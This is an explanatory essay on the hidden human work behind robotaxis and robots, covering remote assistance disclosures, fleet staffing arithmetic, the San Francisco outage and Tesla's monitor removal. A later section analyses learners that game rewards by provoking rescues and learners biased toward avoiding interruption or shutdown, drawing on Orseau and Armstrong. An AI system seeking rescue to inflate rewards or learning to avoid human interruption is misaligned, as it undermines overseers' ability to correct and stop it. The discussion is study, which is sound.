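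Waymo's position is less clear-cut than Peña's answer suggests. A specially trained US team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that no other assistants can move a stopped car. A person who chooses when a car moves and at what angle is close to driving it, but Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training.

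Markey's staff compared the answers, and asked for more details, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026):

| Company | Where assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Reason for not giving the frequency of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given | Commercially sensitive |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 | Confidential, and not comparable between companies |
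| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | None in its letter |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Trade secrets and harm to its competitive position |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst | None in its letter |

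The Markey report treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a danger, but a tenth of a second matters little when staff are only giving advice, because the exchange takes several seconds. Delay matters much more in remote driving. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres, before the driver has begun to react. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely in service, did not disclose its delay.

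Another objection is that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules and tests them on each type of request, which may matter more than the licence, but it has not published their error rates.

### What they kept back

None of the seven companies said how often its vehicles get help. Waymo also withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles, its operating procedures and a list of incidents to which remote assistance had contributed. It argued that competitors could learn about its engineering progress and growth plans, and that disclosing some of the material would endanger national security. May Mobility withheld the same categories as confidential. Motional, by contrast, said remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles.

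These reasons are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. An operating manual might well help a competitor or an attacker. A yearly average of requests per mile seems less likely to help an attacker, although investors and competitors would learn something about costs from it.

Waymo also argued that the number of requests is not material, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. It could address that problem by publishing both the number of requests that cars send and the number that people answer. May Mobility pointed out that companies count differently, which is a good reason for a common definition.

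### Three measures of help

Requests per mile, the share of time with assistance and workers per vehicle are easy to confuse. Two of them are linked by

share of time assisted = requests per mile × miles per hour × hours per request.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars averages 20 miles per hour, each car asks for help every 10 miles, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Each car then makes two requests per hour and gets one minute of help, which is 1.7 per cent of the time. The whole fleet would keep 17 assistants busy.

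Now suppose that new software cuts requests for help to one every 100 miles, but the remaining cases are hard and take ten minutes each. Each car then gets two minutes of help per hour, or 3.3 per cent of the time, and the fleet keeps 33 assistants busy. The human work has doubled, even though requests have fallen to a tenth of their earlier rate. Requests per mile measure only how often help is requested, so the share of time is also needed to show how much help the cars get.

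Workers per vehicle is mainly a measure of cost, and it depends on who counts as a worker. A company needs more assistants than the average workload requires, because requests can arrive all at once in a power cut. It also takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week to staff one desk around the clock. Waymo therefore needs about 300 assistants to keep 70 on duty, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Counting cleaners, mechanics and recovery crews would add many more workers.

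Measures of the human work behind Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, vary widely. Guillaud (2026) writes in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* that Cruise had 1.5 workers per taxi, who stepped in every 2 to 5 kilometres. The New York Times published the figures in November 2023, but gave the interval as 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the interval counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before anyone looked. He said that cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Cruise also told CNBC that it had one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

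These figures are consistent with one another. On a fleet of 300 cars, 1.5 workers per car makes 450 people, but only 15 to 20 assistants would be on duty at once. Round-the-clock cover would take about 63 to 84 people, so most of the 450 must have done other work. If a car averages 15 miles per hour and asks for help every five miles, it makes three requests an hour, and help for 3 per cent of the time means 36 seconds per request. The figure of 1.5 workers per taxi therefore does not show that people were secretly driving the cars.

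The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on Waymo's undisclosed figure. In February 2026, its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are driving at any moment. Seventy assistants, each helping one car at a time, could help for at most 4.4 per cent of the driving time, and for less if they pause between requests. They therefore cannot be controlling the whole fleet continuously.

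The headcount is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. If an answer takes a minute, 70 people can answer 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles driven. If it takes ten seconds, they could answer about one per mile. They might also spend much of their shift waiting, so the actual rate could be lower. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

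### Robots with people behind them

Humanoid robots have given the public a more obvious reason for suspicion. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, recalls that Tesla's humanoids relied on human help at its "We, Robot" event in 2024, and describes a widely shared video in which a robot copied its operator taking off a headset and then fell over. Remote control is a fair way to show what a robot's body can do, but it provides no evidence about the policy that will eventually control that body. An audience cannot tell whether a robot is being remotely controlled unless the company explains it.

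Some companies openly sell remote human work as part of the product. When 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, in October 2025, it told customers they could schedule an employee to guide the robot through chores it could not yet do. Such a session gets the chore done and can also record a demonstration, but the operator has to see inside the customer's home. Motional's assistants, by comparison, can use only the cameras and sensors outside the car, and cannot see or hear the passengers.

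Remote workers can do a lot even when they advise a robot rather than drive it. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia guided Kiwibot's food-delivery robots in Berkeley by setting points for them to follow every five to ten seconds. The robots moved themselves from one point to the next, so this was closer to assistance than to driving with a joystick, but a person was involved almost all the time. The report is several years old and isn't evidence of how delivery robots work today.

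Recording demonstrations can be hard physical work. In 2024, Tesla advertised a job collecting data for its humanoid robot, which involved wearing a motion-capture suit and headset and walking for more than seven hours a day. In the robot experiments on corrections, people also had to reset the scene between attempts, and recorded hours usually don't include that time.

### Shifts, pressure and pay

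The letters to Markey describe some working conditions, though only from the employers' side. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts on three or four days a week. Tesla's typically actively work 7.5 hours, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's shifts last about nine hours, some of them at night, and assistants can log out when they are tired.

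Assistants who wait for a request avoid some of the vigilance problem that safety drivers face, because the vehicle alerts them. But they join a situation partway through and have to understand it from camera images within seconds, much like Bainbridge's operators who take over without a feel for the process. Waymo judges them partly on how quickly they handle requests, and immediately suspends their certification after a mistake until they retrain. Measuring speed could encourage hasty answers, while the penalty for mistakes encourages care. Without error rates, nobody outside the company can tell which effect is stronger.

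None of the letters includes a wage. According to The Straits Times, Markey criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid labour abroad. Pay in the Philippines is probably lower than in Michigan, and outside contractors help to manage Waymo's staff there, but that does not establish what the assistants earn. Waymo emphasises the jobs it brings to American cities, including those for mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) presents an interview with a worker at one of its depots who deals with what passengers leave behind. Guillaud, drawing on that interview, calls Waymo's treatment of workers deplorable, but one interview cannot show how common such problems are.

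### Is the work hidden?

The companies had not hidden their use of remote assistance, although Markey's office describes it as largely unknown to the public before the office's investigation. Waymo explained its system in a 2024 blog post with videos, Zoox published a report and videos, and Aurora says it has discussed the subject publicly since 2019. Passengers who had not seen this material might still be surprised to learn of remote assistance, and even careful readers could not find out how often vehicles receive help.

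The companies' main defence is that assistants advise and do not drive. Waymo's staffing figures support this, at least in that most of its driving happens without human help. A car that asks for help can still count as Level 4, provided it can stop safely if no answer comes. All seven companies say their vehicles can do this or can reject unsafe advice.

That second assurance is limited, because a car can reject bad advice only if its software can detect that the advice is bad, and it often requests help because the software is uncertain. If the software cannot determine whether a bus ahead has its stop sign out, and the assistant wrongly answers that it does not, the car has to check the answer with the same cameras and software that left it uncertain. The Markey report cites a similar case, in which the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after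 relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The case shows that advice can contribute to a dangerous act even though the software does all the driving. It doesn't show that overseas staff are the problem, because the report does not establish where the assistant worked or whether delay played a part.

Critics reply that a company cannot ask the public to treat assistance as minor while refusing to say how often it happens. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a high count alone would not prove that the cars are unsafe or barely autonomous. A car might request help every mile because it is cautious, or never request it because it is overconfident. The most important factor is what the car would have done without an answer. Safety depended on the assistant if the car would have driven into a closed road, but if it would have pulled over, the assistant only saved the passenger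 a delay.

A company could settle much of the dispute by reporting the following for each city and software version:

- Requests per 1,000 miles, with the number that people answered and the number of answers that changed the car's plan.
- The share of driving time with assistance, and the slowest response times as well as the average.
- Every use of remote driving, with its distance and speed.
- Assistants on duty compared with cars on the road, and the number of recoveries by field crews.
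- Wrong answers found in reviews of a random sample, and what the car did with them.

Companies could also replay a sample of requests without the human answer to estimate what would have happened, as Waymo has done with takeovers. An independent auditor could check the results without publishing sensitive recordings. Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance in 2025. That audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance or driving, but it did not provide a public count of how often the cars need help.

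### What the law requires

California's rules go furthest among the rules and proposals that came out of this dispute. In April 2026, the California DMV dropped the disengagement count and set qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update to the state's regulations on self-driving vehicles since 2018. According to the law firm guide *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026), the reports a company must file depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. The published lists of what these reports cover do not include a count of requests for remote help.

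California then passed a separate law, SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises its main terms. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. They must also send the state quarterly data on how quickly crews and companies respond to incidents, and the state will publish summary statistics. The summary mentions no duty to report how often vehicles ask for assistance, the figure all seven companies withheld.

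An earlier version of the bill would have gone much further, requiring at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis and requiring assistants as well as remote drivers to be in the United States, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. With one assistant on duty for about 43 vehicles, Waymo would have needed roughly 14 times as many. The bill's sponsor was a union, SEIU California, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that the bill imposed rigid rules instead of performance standards. That is a fair criticism of the staffing ratio, which ignores how much help the cars need, but a poor argument against publishing the figures, because regulators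 need them to judge performance.

In January 2026, Senator Markey's office announced the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would require reports of miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries. These reports would help the public compare companies, but the announcement does not list remote-assistance requests among the required data. In a letter of 31 March, his office called for federal oversight of remote operations, and Axios reports that he asked NHTSA to investigate.

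The California law also makes the line between assistance and driving more important, because it requires remote drivers to be in the United States. Its official summary mentions no such requirement for assistants, so Waymo can apparently keep its staff in the Philippines. A company that wants to use lower-paid workers abroad has a reason to classify borderline work, such as setting a new point every few seconds for the vehicle to follow, as assistance.

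## What happens when the supervisor is removed or cannot keep up?

Because the supervisor ends every bad episode, a policy's recorded experience rarely shows what would have happened next. When a company takes the supervisor out of the car, or relies on one office to help hundreds of cars at once, it finds out how much of the earlier performance came from people.

### How a policy comes to depend on rescue

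If an operator always stops a robot arm just before it drops a cup, the training data contains near-drops and corrections but no dropped cups, so the arm isn't trained on what to do after a drop. Once the arm works alone, it will eventually drop a cup, and it may keep pouring. This is covariate shift again, here caused by the supervisor preventing every drop during training.

Reinforcement learning can also give a robot an incentive to need help. Suppose a robot can insert a plug in two ways. The direct method succeeds 70 per cent of the time without help. The other method always jams the plug, after which the operator steps in and gets it into the socket 95 per cent of the time. If the reward records only whether the plug went in, the jamming method is worth 0.95 and the direct method 0.70, so the robot learns to jam the plug. If a jammed plug goes in only 10 per cent of the time without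 the operator, removing the operator cuts success from 95 to 10 per cent, although the direct method would have succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each intervention would prevent this, because the jamming method would then be worth only 0.65. Short takeovers, which Luo and colleagues recommend for HIL-SERL, have a similar purpose.

Rescues also make a success rate hard to interpret. If the policy completes a share p of its attempts alone and a person rescues a share q of the rest, then

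success with help = p + (1 − p) × q.

If the supervisor rescues 95 per cent of failures (q = 0.95), a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone scores 98 per cent with help, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time alone scores 99. Halving the policy's own failures raises the supervised score by only one point, so robot researchers also test policies without help. The Sirius robot, for example, completed every task with help but sometimes failed alone. Robots trained with takeovers can still learn to work without them, as the HIL-SERL robots did when they succeeded in all their test attempts.

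### Interruptions that bias learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how a machine can learn a task without also learning to avoid or seek interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The owners still want the robot to fetch boxes, but these interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting.

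Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules move the value of an action towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action the robot actually took)

To simplify the example, suppose each run ends after one job and γ is 0.9. Going outside earns nothing by itself. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than sorting is worth. Sarsa weights each value by how often that outcome happened, so it gets 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, and the robot stays indoors.

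The result also depends on how the software records the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong treat a shutdown as an action that the robot was made to take. If the log instead recorded that the robot tried to carry a box and got nothing, the value of carrying would fall to 0.5, and Q-learning would keep the robot indoors too. To fix Sarsa, they update it with the action that the policy would have chosen without the interruption. In a car, that action is the unexecuted plan, which a good takeover log already contains.

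They warn that deleting interrupted runs is also likely to introduce bias. If a driver cuts short the 20 worst of 100 left turns and engineers delete those 20, the other 80 make the turn look safer than it is.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as well as the best uninterrupted policy. They prove that Q-learning and their modified Sarsa have this property, but their proofs require the machine to keep trying every action in every situation and some interruptions to fail. These failures can become rarer over time, but they would still be unacceptable in a brake pedal. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning values, can easily be made safely interruptible.

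Orseau and Armstrong's aim conflicts with RLIF's. They assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so an interruption is only a disturbance. RLIF has no other reward, so interruptions are its only evidence of what people want. Nobody has written down a complete reward for driving, so ignoring interruptions there would waste information. But a car that learns to avoid interruptions may also learn to avoid places where its supervisor gets nervous.

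### When every vehicle asks at once

Taking the driver out of a car does not end human help if the car can still call an office. If N vehicles each send r requests per hour and each request takes s hours to answer, about

N × r × s

workers are busy at any moment. Take 800 cars that each send one request an hour, with 30 seconds per answer. On average, 800 × 1 × 30/3,600, or about 6.7, workers are busy. If the cars' requests are unrelated, the number of busy workers typically varies by about the square root of the average, here 2.6, so 15 workers would nearly always be enough.

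Now suppose the power fails and the traffic lights go dark. Each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, and each answer takes a full minute because the junctions are confusing. The formula gives 800 × 12 × 1/60 = 160 workers. If only 70 are on duty, they answer 70 requests a minute and take about 11.4 minutes to answer every car once. Each car drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 6.4, so more than half the fleet is stationary at any moment, causing congestion that may lead to more requests.

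Staffing for the average day offers no protection against this, because a shared cause raises r for every car simultaneously.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation, a check Waymo introduced early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation built up faster than staff could answer them.

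Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The city's emergency and transport departments gave theirs in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals, with no notable problems for several hours | |
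| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power | |
| 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and waiting cars stand at junctions | |
| 17:14 | | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | |
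| 18:00–20:00 | | Reports of incidents peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

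Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says its staff were too busy to record many others. Stalled cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42. But the outage also raised emergency calls by about 40 per cent, mostly for reasons unrelated to the cars, and the city says it cannot separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage.

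Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, which could have cut cars off from their assistants. Waymo instead blamed the backlog. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed operational management rather than the driving software. Robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if assistants treat each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

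Waymo now has alerts for sudden surges in requests and can mark a district as blacked out. Its product director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars at dark lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This reduces r when it would otherwise rise, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are imperfect evidence that the cars don't need that check, since people may have confirmed some of the crossings. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

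### The Fourth of July

The next large failure, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). Waymo cars blocked junctions as the crowd left, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars got stuck in the show's only parking area. In a letter to the state, the mayor wrote that the cars had blocked key streets and trapped public shuttles.

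The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) describes dozens of stalled cars, several of which ran out of charge. In its statement in Fox News' *Waymo drives through exploding firework in San Francisco*, Waymo mentions only "several" vehicles and blames extreme congestion. None of these accounts gives a count of stops like the one for December or shows that remote assistants were overloaded.

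Waymo's changes for power cuts would not have helped here, and remote advice cannot move a car when the road is full or the car's battery is flat. The workload formula still applies, but to roadside crews. If 30 cars each need a crew for an hour, ten crews need three hours, plus travel time through the same traffic.

The fleet is also growing, from about 3,000 vehicles in February to nearly 4,000 by August. SFMTA wants companies to update their emergency plans whenever they add cars or expand their area. In its answers to the commission, Waymo opposes having to attest again to its on-road experience each time it expands. That is reasonable for driving skill, but the formula is evidence for SFMTA's position on emergency plans. Doubling the fleet doubles the requests in the same blackout, even if each car drives as well as before.

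### Tesla takes the monitors out

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Some supervision continued after that date. Chase cars reportedly followed some of the first driverless vehicles, and remote staff could still take control at low speed. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

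Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, when all the cars carried monitors. Motorhead counts 24 in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September 2026. That is about 18 crashes per million miles with monitors and 12 without. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 34 with monitors and from 8 to 18 without them, so these figures can't show whether removing the monitors made the service safer or more dangerous. Motorhead emphasises the trend, with three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The rise is a reason to look closer, but the fleet's mileage was also changing.

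Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a remote worker was driving, three of them after the first monitors left. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the worker took control. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the two earlier crashes. In one, the remote driver mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and in the other the car hit a barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Five of the service's 43 reported crashes therefore happened during remote driving, although remote driving probably makes up a tiny share of the service's mileage. A safety case should include harm caused by rescues, which is the term t in the fuller harm formula.

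In September 2026, Tesla also put the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, into service in Austin. It crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Only four of those crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver, so the total is weak evidence of the effect of removing the driver. As of late November, Tesla still could not offer paid driverless rides in California, according to Motorhead.

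### Waymo's slower withdrawal

Waymo first ran cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. In between, it kept drivers in most of its cars. From January 2019 to September 2020, it drove 65,000 miles there with nobody at the wheel, compared with 6.1 million with drivers in 2019 alone. Waymo replayed the takeovers from those supervised miles in simulation. It later went through similar stages in San Francisco. California encourages this by issuing separate permits for pilot programmes and full deployment, and for services with and without a driver.

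Tesla began removing monitors seven months after opening its service, when it had far less experience on those streets than Waymo had around Phoenix. Tesla also had data from billions of miles driven by customers, but that data reflects how the car and driver perform together. Even a slow withdrawal does not guarantee safety. Waymo had built a careful record with individual cars, but this did not prepare it for a blackout that affected hundreds of them.

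### Withdrawing help safely

The first step is to test the robot or vehicle without human help. A robot arm can fail and try again. For cars, engineers can leave requests for help unanswered in a simulator or on a closed track and check whether each car finds a safe place to stop. They can also rehearse a surge in which every car in a district requests help at once. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to take part in exercises with city agencies, on paper and, where requested, on the road.

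A company can then withdraw people in stages, for example from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to an office where each worker watches one car, then to an office where workers only answer requests. Before each stage, the company needs to set a rule for when to put people back.

Crash counts alone make a weak stopping rule. Suppose a company considers 0.5 airbag crashes per million miles acceptable and will bring back drivers if it sees four or more in the first 2 million driverless miles. A fleet that meets the standard has about a 2 per cent chance of triggering the rule, but a fleet four times as dangerous has only a 57 per cent chance. The rule should also cover more common events, such as hard braking, long stops and requests that nobody answers in time.

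Fleets need a rule for responding to overload sooner than Waymo did in December, when it suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Software could stop accepting new trips once requests take longer than, say, a minute to answer, and send cars to park while traffic is still moving.

If no help comes, the car must make a safe stop on its own, as Level 4 requires. But a stop that is safe for one car can be a hazard when a whole fleet stops. The president of the local firefighters' union told city supervisors that robotaxis travel in lines, and "if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into paperweights", KQED reports. A good fallback for a fleet would have cars leave the traffic lane, keep some charge in reserve and let firefighters move them quickly. Since July 2026, California law has also required companies to staff a phone line that connects first responders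 to a person within 30 seconds, but that line can also get more calls than its staff can answer.

### Can software replace the supervisor?

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained a second network to imitate a person's decisions to intervene. This "blocker" then took over from the person and stopped a reinforcement learner from doing anything catastrophic. In Atari games, a person supervised the learner for four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without slowing the learner down.

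An ordinary reinforcement learner failed in the same tests because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. A learner that gets good at avoiding disasters encounters few of them, so it may lose what it learned about avoiding them. A blocker that stays in place protects against this, but a policy whose supervisor leaves after training has no such protection.

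Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to harder environments because it would need too much human labour. As a rough example from driving, suppose a blocker needs 100 examples of hazardous errors, and the car makes one every 10,000 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. A person would have to watch for 400 hours per example, or 40,000 hours in total, which is about 20 years of full-time work. Collecting the examples takes even longer as the policy improves. A blocker also copies its teacher's late reactions and misses whatever the teacher missed.

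A system that blocks an unsafe action must also supply a replacement. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a design by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy trained on human demonstrations. This suits a car better than blocking alone, because a moving car always needs a steering command, but the safe policy can also fail in some situations.

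*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by using an intervention agent that decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. The agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so it can adapt as the policy's mistakes change. A person still serves as an external safety backstop.
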